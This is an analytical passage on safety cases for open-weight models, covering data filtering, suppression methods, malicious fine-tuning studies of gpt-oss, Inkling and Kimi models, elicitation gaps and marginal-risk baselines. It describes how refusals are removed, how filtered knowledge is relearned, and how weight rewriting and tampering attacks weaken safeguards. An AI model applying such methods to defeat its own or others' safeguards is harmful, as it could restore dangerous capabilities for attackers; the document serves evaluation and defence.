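Filters miss some documents, and a model can learn part of a subject from neighbouring ones. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore combines filtering with suppression. It also uses medicine as the stand-in, and first removes the most medical documents, which make up a fifth of the training tokens. Then, once every 50 steps of pretraining, it reverses the direction of training for one step on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The model keeps learning everything else during the ordinary steps in between.

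They fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. The results, in millions of tokens, were:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering plus RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
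| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In models of about 1 billion parameters, DETER raised the requirement for training the missing knowledge back in to more than 20 times that for filtering alone, with little damage to general ability. Adding unlearning to filtering helped much less, and its advantage did not grow steadily with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all these budgets are small. By the earlier rule of thumb for compute, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 can do that in 32 seconds, for less than three cents. Without suppression, the filtered model would take under two seconds. An attacker would not notice the twentyfold increase because the starting point is so low.

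The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning for 300 million tokens, while the largest document-filtered model in this comparison matched its unfiltered counterpart after 100,000. The experiments differ in model size and subject, but the way they measure recovery probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, which a model may achieve largely by learning the papers' style and vocabulary, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. In longer runs, DETER kept its lead over document filtering on medical exam questions until the end of the attack, well after the loss on medical papers had recovered, although token filtering had matched DETER by then. A safety case should therefore measure recovery on tasks as close as possible to the harm in question, because a general loss figure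 could make a safeguard look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Why removing information does not guarantee resistance

If a filter could remove every trace of a subject, it might seem to follow that relearning must be slow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, from October 2026, proves that it doesn't. A very small model is enough to show why. Let the input x be either 1 or −1, let the correct answer be x itself, and let the model answer ax, where a is its only weight. The developer releases it with a = 0. It then answers 0 to everything, so its answers contain no information about the right one. Its loss is

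L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes the model perfect. The model had no knowledge at first, but its structure made the knowledge very easy to acquire. A large model that has learned ordinary biology may likewise learn the hazardous part easily.

The paper also shows that two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still learn at different speeds, because some changes to a network's weights leave its answers unchanged but alter the effect of each training step. Any guarantee based only on the released model's knowledge would therefore have to hold for the fastest-learning model that gives the same answers.

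The authors tested this on the published *Deep Ignorance* models, with short runs of 293 training steps. Without any rewriting, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the examples used in training, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. The filtered model reached 69.3% after a rewriting that took little compute and did not change its answers. The authors could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it looked more tamper-resistant than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

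That conclusion goes further than the evidence. On questions held back from training, the filtered model with rewritten weights scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. Some of the gap therefore remained, although the difference is uncertain with only three runs each. The runs were also far shorter than the original 10,000-step attacks. Still, the experiment shows that part of a model's measured resistance can come from the form in which the developer happened to store the weights, which an attacker can change with almost no effort. The effect was larger for unlearning. In a single comparison on a very small language model, the same kind of rewriting cut the steps needed to relearn a task from 280 to 25.

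A developer that reports a recovery curve should say which training methods the red team tried and whether the team looked for faster-learning versions of the model. A result from one standard method may reflect the method as much as the filter.

### From small models to the frontier

Rathi and Radford's models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Glarou and Jaggi's largest had about 1 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest of these. For the trends to apply to Kimi K3, they would have to continue over a much wider range of model sizes than anyone has tested.

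Some of the results for larger models are encouraging. Token filtering removed more medical ability from them, and DETER's advantage over plain filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times. But Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's figures show the same pattern. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so recovery from document filtering took roughly 0.006% of the pretraining tokens for the smallest model and 0.0005% for the largest. With DETER, the share also fell, from about 0.017% to 0.010%. If this trend continues, undoing a filter will take an ever smaller fraction of the training needed to build the model.

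A filter that misses one relevant document in a hundred will leave 30 times as many for the model to learn from if the dataset is 30 times larger. Larger models are also better at inferring what their training data doesn't state directly, so they may work out more of the missing knowledge from the related subjects that a filter leaves in place.

Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for weapons. Medical papers are plentiful and free, so an attacker could easily find data to restore medical knowledge. Hazardous texts are scarcer and harder to judge, which should make recovery harder than these experiments suggest. But answering exam questions and predicting text are much easier than guiding someone through months of practical work, so the tests may miss abilities that matter or overstate what a model could do in practice. *Deep Ignorance* used the closest stand-in and the largest models,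 but it tested only multiple-choice knowledge, in models not trained to follow instructions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a model near the frontier and published a comparison. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this stage. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material mixed into its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the general coding tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

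Moonshot then ran both versions on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same test, the previous model, K3, solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

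The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But new training had raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and the filter removed only 9.5 of those points, leaving five-sixths of the gain. Maier considers 81% high for a model that anyone can download, but credits Moonshot for publishing a comparison that other developers could be asked to match.

The effect is probably smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data from the beginning of pretraining. K3.1 Pro started from K3 and inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. Exploiting software also depends heavily on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. A model can lack a rare biological fact and still be a good general assistant, but it is hard to see how a model could be excellent at programming without understanding why programs fail.

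Nobody has published a test of how much fine-tuning would bring the released model back to 90.5%. The outside test from November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, dealt with refusals and did not cover restoring the missing data. The model's size would be an obstacle for many attackers, since its weights alone would fill 70 H100s. Training data would be less of an obstacle than in biology, because researchers publish a great deal about software flaws so that others can fix them.

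Moonshot can best run this test because it has both versions of the model and the material it removed. It could fine-tune the released version on that material and publish the curve. For a derivative claim, the curve's starting point matters more than its slope. If a model that solves 81% of these tasks is already above the threshold T, an attacker doesn't need to recover the missing knowledge. If T lies between 81% and 90.5%, the whole safety case depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

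## Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it

Before releasing a model, a developer can learn much of what an attacker could do with it by training a private copy to be as dangerous as possible and testing that copy. The developer then bases its release decision on the copy's scores. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab did a similar study of Inkling in July 2026.

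In outline, the developer does the following:

1. It chooses the attacker's budget and the kinds of harm to test.
2. It removes the copy's refusals, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability.
3. It trains the copy on the dangerous subject and gives it tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser.
4. It runs the same tests on the original, the copy and other models.
5. It compares the copy's best score with the danger threshold T, or with what existing models can do.

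Elicitation is the effort spent to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Let Ĥ(B) be the best score that the red team reaches with budget B, and H(B) the true worst case, as before. The elicitation gap is

e(B) = H(B) − Ĥ(B)

Ĥ(B) is a lower bound on H(B), so the gap between them can be negative only because of random noise. When Ĥ(B) is below T, the derivative claim is true only if the gap is smaller than T − Ĥ(B), and nobody can measure the gap directly.

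The private copy is also more dangerous than anything the developer plans to publish, so the developer has to guard it against theft. OpenAI did not release its copies and described their training only in general terms. This was sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues instead wanted to find the upper limit of misuse. They worked with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models OpenAI was about to publish.

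OpenAI's simulated attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on the harmful subject, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a great deal of extra training on the finished one. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods and the software that trains its own reasoning models, with a level of skill that few real attackers could match.

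The researchers first made a version without refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a hard science exam. They then trained for biology and cybersecurity separately. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged gpt-oss far below the threshold for it and thought a little more training would not change that.

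### Biology results

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training tasks came from public and internal biology datasets. The team added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because the model had been furthest behind experts at this in early experiments. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

The team then ran four tests of its own. The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

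| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above experts, below o3, about level with the open-weight models |
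| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose errors in protocols that are not available online | Set by 12 specialists with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |

Refusals can mislead a developer about what a model can do. In the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored higher than the experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, then tested the models together with OpenAI. Its four tests covered knowledge about pathogens, methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned copies scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. The result is less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, in which the copy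 scored below o3 on three of four tests.

The team also tried running the model many times and taking the most popular answer, which didn't help.

### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that scored similarly on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as they had gpt-oss. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, whereas it should have fallen behind if the cut had worked.

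This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering brought hazardous-biology scores down to chance. Half of a biology collection is still a lot of training data, and it will usually contain any well-known fact. Casper and colleagues suggest that the results of filtering depend heavily on how a developer carries it out, and complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

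Wallace and colleagues also conclude that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on additional biology texts. But they admit elsewhere in the paper that putting back the documents the filter removed might raise scores further. OpenAI still has those documents and could test this.

### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 challenges that were written for high-school or university competitions or had no stated level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could use a terminal, standard security software and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions. The team also used five "cyber ranges", emulated networks in which the model has to complete a chain of steps.

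Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On the cyber ranges, no model, including o3, solved anything without hints.

Removing refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Browsing hardly helped either. Even after training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on work of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, or having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

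An attacker can also just try again. The team modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent. Suppose p is 30%. Four independent attempts would then be enough for a 76% chance. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is only 0.23, it needs about 367 attempts to reach 75%. That is also the number that the team estimated gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could afford so many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

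### What the gpt-oss scores can support

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. The findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. They are relevant to both the derivative claim and the marginal claim, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

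For the derivative claim, o3 links the scores to a danger threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", a level in its Preparedness Framework that in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The argument is

h(worst gpt-oss) ≤ h(o3) and h(o3) < T, so h(worst gpt-oss) < T

The margin in the first step looks small, because SecureBio's results were about the same for the models, but the margin in the second step is unknown. On 17 July 2025, nineteen days before the study appeared, OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT Agent, a newer model that it treated as High in biology. If that classification was right, the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. Scores for ChatGPT Agent on the same tests would have helped readers judge how close the fine-tuned copy was to the threshold.

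OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open-weight ones, which makes its result for the marginal claim more cautious. Testing the rivals without fine-tuning understates what people can already do with them, so gpt-oss looks like a larger addition than it was. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about most of the differences in set-up. The three to five points by which gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 might have disappeared if DeepSeek R1 had received the same training.

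Both claims are limited by the tests behind them. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, and none of the benchmarks had a novice working with the model, although High is defined by help to novices. A model may write better answers than experts and still fail to get a beginner through laboratory work, or be worse than experts at debugging a protocol and still know more than the beginner does. Some margins of error were also several percentage points wide, about as large as the differences between models.

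The scores are also only lower bounds. The team acknowledges that its training sets were fairly small and uneven. They covered cryptography puzzles well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team's tools were also basic, and other researchers had already done better by dividing the work among several AI agents.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which are both cheap. The extra training on biology and hacking, which accounts for most of the assumed budget, added much less. As far as OpenAI could tell, then, H(B) for gpt-oss rose steeply at small budgets and was nearly flat after that, so a well-funded attacker had little advantage over one with a small budget.

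That may not hold for other models. Moonshot's post-training raised its model's score for exploiting software flaws far more, so further training can add a lot of cyber ability when there is enough of it and the data suits the task. OpenAI trained on only 264 practice challenges, and its model had already had most of the useful training. A developer that releases a lightly trained model should expect an attacker's fine-tuning to keep improving it for longer.

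Attackers also get better tools after the test. OpenAI used o3 to create some of the training exercises, and anyone repeating the attack today can use much stronger models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this change for Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers left some viral data out of its training. Other researchers partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning. This work used to take experience in computational biology, but with AI coding assistants people now need less of it.

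### The Inkling study

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October of that year, and found tests of a modified model reported only for gpt-oss. Some other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), dated 15 July, Thinking Machines Lab says it tested "refusal-suppressed variants" on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same tests for the smaller model, which followed two weeks later. The company concluded that neither model gave people material help beyond what other open-weight models already offered.

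The company published much less evidence than OpenAI did. Neither card gives scores for the altered versions. The company's longer post on its release policy describes the work as a study of worst-case capabilities but gives no scores or budget either, so readers can't estimate the recovery cost or compare the result with the one for gpt-oss. The cards also don't make clear whether the company only suppressed refusals or also trained the models on dangerous subjects, as OpenAI did. A test that only suppresses refusals measures a model's existing capabilities and misses any that further training could add.

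The published scores on ordinary tests support the company's statement that Inkling was not at the frontier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. If ability in dangerous subjects roughly follows general ability, an attacker would have had little reason to prefer Inkling. But that is an inference from other subjects, and a fine-tuning study is meant to measure ability in the dangerous subjects directly.

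Testing Inkling-Small separately was worthwhile, because it may be more useful than Inkling to someone with little money. It has 276 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion, but it scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (80.2% against 77.6%). It was also less resistant to adversarial prompts (71.6% against 78.0%). In compressed form, it runs on a single B300, a recent Nvidia chip, while Inkling needs four.

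By November the company's models had improved so much that its July results were out of date. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small. It scored 46% on a test of automating work, up from Inkling-Small's 5%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China if its weights were published. The company can't rely on Inkling's modest ranking to justify releasing a model that ranks much closer to the top.

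Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small through its own fine-tuning service, Tinker, before publishing the weights (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It planned to release the weights the following week, after outsiders had finished their safety tests. Until the release, customers could fine-tune the model but not download the results. This schedule let the company stop the release if the tests went badly.

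Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning in this way would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it would learn more about misuse by watching. One week is a very short time to observe misuse, and anyone planning serious harm could wait to download the model and fine-tune it unmonitored.

### Independent teams with access to the weights

The most direct way to check the elicitation gap is to have a second team fine-tune the model separately. If the developer's best copy scores 41 and an outside team gets another copy to 47, the developer's gap was at least six points. If a third team uses different methods and also gets no higher than 47, that is some evidence that 47 is close to the highest score fine-tuning can reach, although all three teams may have missed a better method.

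An outside team can check the attack only if it does the training itself. SecureBio scored copies that OpenAI had trained, so it checked the measurements but not the attack. Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Early access doesn't necessarily include permission to change the weights, so a safety case should state what the testers could do.

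A full-access audit would give the auditors the weights, any pretrained version that the developer also plans to publish, and enough computing time to match the assumed attacker. If the developer filtered its training data, the auditors should also get the removed material, since they can't collect in a few weeks what an attacker might gather over several months. They should work under the same security as the developer's own red team, because their copies of the model are just as dangerous.

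Tests by outsiders have often produced different results from the original tests, as they did for tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues know of no such method that withstood more than several hundred training steps when outsiders attacked it. A developer about to launch a model has as little reason to look for a successful attack as the inventors of a defence do.

Limited funding and legal risk also make this testing harder. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on open-weight models. That is generous for a university group, but a seven-figure budget is at least 20 times larger. According to Casper and colleagues, some large open-weight developers don't consistently promise to refrain from legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and some create legal or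 technical obstacles to such testing.

### Several kinds of attack

OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but a real attacker can choose any method. A tampering attack is any change to a model's weights or internal activity meant to bring out harmful behaviour, including the pruning, merging and steering mentioned earlier. Casper and colleagues report that no existing set of tests covers all these attacks.

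Researchers have also begun to use tampering attacks to evaluate models more generally. Che and colleagues argued in 2025 that these attacks test capabilities more rigorously than prompts alone. If a small change to the weights brings out an ability, the model probably had most of it already, and someone might eventually find a prompt that does the same. Developers of hosted models can therefore use tampering as an early warning, even though their customers can't change the weights. Users of an open-weight model can also carry out the attack themselves.

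*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes BioRiskEval, a test for models trained on biological sequences. Safety work on these models has lagged behind work on chatbots. Testers fine-tune a model to see whether filtered abilities return. They also probe it, which means reading information from its internal activity, to find dangerous knowledge that it still has but doesn't show in its ordinary output, and that fine-tuning alone could miss.

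Nobody can test every attack at every setting, because fine-tuning alone involves choices of data, learning rate, method and length. A team could reasonably begin with the attacks that take the fewest resources, such as direct edits that remove refusals, and then spend most of its budget on the few attacks that did best in short trials. The team should also try combinations, such as the mix of fine-tuning and supplied documents that defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*.

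### Training until the curve flattens

Readers can't tell from a single final score whether more fine-tuning would have raised it. The developer should plot ability against the compute or data used, preferably on a logarithmic axis, and continue until further training makes little difference. If scores rise by five points with each tenfold increase in compute, a red team that stopped at $10,000 should expect an attacker with $1 million to gain another ten. If the last tenfold increase added nothing, the developer has some reason to think that more compute spent the same way won't help.

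A flat curve may show only that the team ran out of useful data. OpenAI's cyber score barely changed, but its training set contained no unknown flaws in real software, and adding some might have made the score rise again. The team should therefore repeat the attack with more data and with better data to see whether the score levels off at the same point.

The developer can also test the red team. Casper and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), among others, on drawing hidden behaviour and abilities out of models that look safe. A developer could train a model to hide a harmless ability, such as solving a certain type of puzzle, and give the model to the team without revealing how strong that ability is. If the team recovers only 70% of the hidden ability, its results on the real model deserve less trust. This test measures how well the team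 brings out abilities a model already has, but it reveals little about how well the team could teach a model something its developer had filtered out.

### Setting the safety margin

Even with these checks, some of the gap will remain. The developer should therefore publish the weights only if

Ĥ(B) + m ≤ T

where m is a safety margin chosen before the tests. It has to cover random error in the scores, attacks that the teams didn't think of, and improvements in methods and tools for as long as the safety case applies. T also has to be a test score here, and deciding which score corresponds to real danger is a judgement that the developer should explain.

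Suppose experts put the threshold at 60. The developer's copy scored 41, the outside team's copy scored 47, and the margin of error is four points. The true score could then be as high as 51, which leaves nine points for anything the tests didn't cover. That is not much, because the outside team found six points that the developer missed, and the weights will stay available for years. The developer could keep the model on its own servers while another team tries, or publish a weaker model instead.

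## Risk added to what is already available

A malicious fine-tuning study shows how dangerous a model can become, but an attacker gains little from a dangerous derivative if existing models already offer the same help. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. For derivatives, it depends on the difference

ΔH(B) = H_new(B) − H_old(B)

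where H_new(B) is the new model's worst-case capability at attack budget B, and H_old(B) is the most help that the same budget buys from everything already available. That includes other people's derivatives, search engines and textbooks.

The budget has to be the same on both sides of the comparison because models with similar scores can differ greatly in price. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro about level with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the same money, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times as often.

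A red team can only measure a lower bound for each term. If e_new and e_old are the elicitation gaps, the measured difference is

Ĥ_new − Ĥ_old = ΔH − (e_new − e_old)

If the team tests the new model and the old ones equally hard and misses about as much on each, the errors cancel. If it fine-tunes the new model but only prompts the old ones, e_old will probably be larger, and the release will seem to add more risk than it does. Missed attacks can therefore make a marginal claim overstate or understate the added risk, whereas they always make a derivative claim look safer than it is.

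### Where the idea comes from

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) credits an early version of the idea to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which compared open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
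2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

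In one of their two examples, finding software flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had used automated tools for decades and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for this. They judged it considerable in the other, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals, and once someone shared such a model, it was much easier to use than Photoshop. The added harm from these images came largely from fine-tuned derivatives.

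The finding about software flaws is out of date, as Kapoor and colleagues thought might happen. They had assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. A claim about marginal risk therefore needs to include a date as well as a budget.

### Choosing the comparator

The simplest baseline is the best open-weight model as published, because its scores are often already available. But an attacker can fine-tune that model too, and OpenAI's gpt-oss study did not account for this.

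Rival open models fine-tuned with equal effort are a better baseline for measuring added risk. The developer has to repeat its red team's work on at least one of them, which could double the cost, but it can download the weights without anyone's permission.

Testing closed models with their safeguards enabled shows what the public can get from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The test should include attempts to evade the safeguards within budget B. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work. The result may change within days if the company fixes a weakness.

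Closed models with their safeguards off show the limit of current capability, but ordinary attackers can't use them that way. They belong in H_old(B) only if the assumed attacker could steal the weights or otherwise get unrestricted access.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a red team with a $50,000 budget fine-tunes a new model until it scores 52 out of 100 on a test of how much it helps with harmful tasks.

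| Comparator (invented scores) | Its score | Difference for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, as published | 38 | +14 |
| Same open model, fine-tuned for $50,000 | 55 | −3 |
| Best closed model, safeguards on | 25 | +27 |
| Same closed model, safeguards off | 80 | −28 |

For an attacker with $50,000 and no special access, the best existing option is the fine-tuned open model, and the developer's model is 3 points below it. A developer that wanted to publish could truthfully say that its model was 28 points below the best existing one, and a critic that it was 27 points above what closed models give the public, but neither figure compares the model with this attacker's best option.

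A negative difference doesn't mean the release makes anyone safer, because the attacker can keep using the older model. The added risk is then zero, or possibly positive if the two models have different strengths. If an attacker could reach 60 by using both, the new model would add five points despite being the weaker of the two.

Whether the new model scores above or below the older one can also depend on the budget. With $1 million, the older model might level off at 57 while the new one reaches 68, which is 11 points higher. A developer that reported only the $50,000 result would miss this increase.

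### Kimi K3 against two comparators

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had announced the model but before it published the weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

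Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the US models and 7.8 points ahead of GLM-5.2. The testers ran the US models with their system-level safeguards disabled to measure the most the models could do, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public versions of those models have the safeguards on, and the assessment does not include scores for them. The 44-point gap therefore measures how far Kimi K3 was from the frontier, but not what publishing its weights would add for someone limited to the public versions.

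GLM-5.2 is a better comparator for that purpose. CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it was released. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 got only to step 11. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It therefore clearly added to the cyber capabilities that people could already get from open models.

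The assessment does not describe fine-tuning any model. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the tasks, so removing refusals would probably have changed little, but further training might have changed a lot. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been trained on answers from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests, and so may have seen few examples of such work. That explanation is speculation, but Moonshot's own post-training later nearly tripled the model's score on an in-house exploit test. Few attackers have Moonshot's data and computing power, but the July scores were evidently well below what Kimi K3 could reach with more training.

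The testers called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route for the attack. Every model faced the same easy conditions, so they matter less for comparing models than for judging what Kimi K3 could do to a real company. AISI planned to test the model further once the weights were public, but its posts still included no such test in late November.

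Frontier models have become more capable since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved a harder simulated network in every completed run. Compared with them, Kimi K3 would look further behind than it did in July, but its weights are as useful to an attacker as they were then.

In its separate July analysis, AISI warned that publishing the weights of highly cyber-capable models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Its figures may slightly understate the open models' capabilities, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

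### When each release becomes the next baseline

The marginal risk from a published model usually falls as other developers release stronger ones, even though its weights remain available. On Moonshot's in-house test, the published K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points above Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier, but slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro therefore appears to add a lot of risk compared with Kimi K3 but none compared with V4.1-Flash.

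Small additions can therefore accumulate. If h₀ is the capability available today and each release adds at most ε, the capability available after n releases is

hₙ ≤ h₀ + nε

Suppose that h₀ is 30, the danger threshold T is 60 and each developer allows its release to add up to three points. The tenth release can reach the threshold even if all ten developers correctly claim to have stayed within that limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Özcan and colleagues similarly complained that OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss was based on "a moving target".

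The standard can also fall suddenly. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that comparisons with competitors let the least responsible company set the baseline. If one company publishes a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others can cite it to justify weakening their own.

One proposed answer is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used, and it recommends that they say so. With a 2023 baseline, the marginal claim becomes

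H_new(B) ≤ H_2023(B) + ε

With a fixed baseline, the right-hand side no longer changes when a competitor publishes a model. At a given budget, the baseline works as an absolute limit, and the marginal claim becomes a derivative claim with T set at H_2023(B) + ε. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such static standards are consistent and clear but could hold a developer back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

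A developer could also keep the moving baseline and add an absolute ceiling, T. It would publish a model only if the model added little risk and the risk from its worst derivative stayed below T. Small increases in risk could then add up only as far as T. T would be hard to choose because catastrophes are rare and the absolute risk is hard to estimate, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

The ceiling can change over time. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of capability depends on how well society can withstand misuse, for example through checks on orders for synthetic DNA or better software security. Under their approach, a developer could justify raising T by showing that defences had improved. A competitor's release would not justify raising it, because it would not improve defences.

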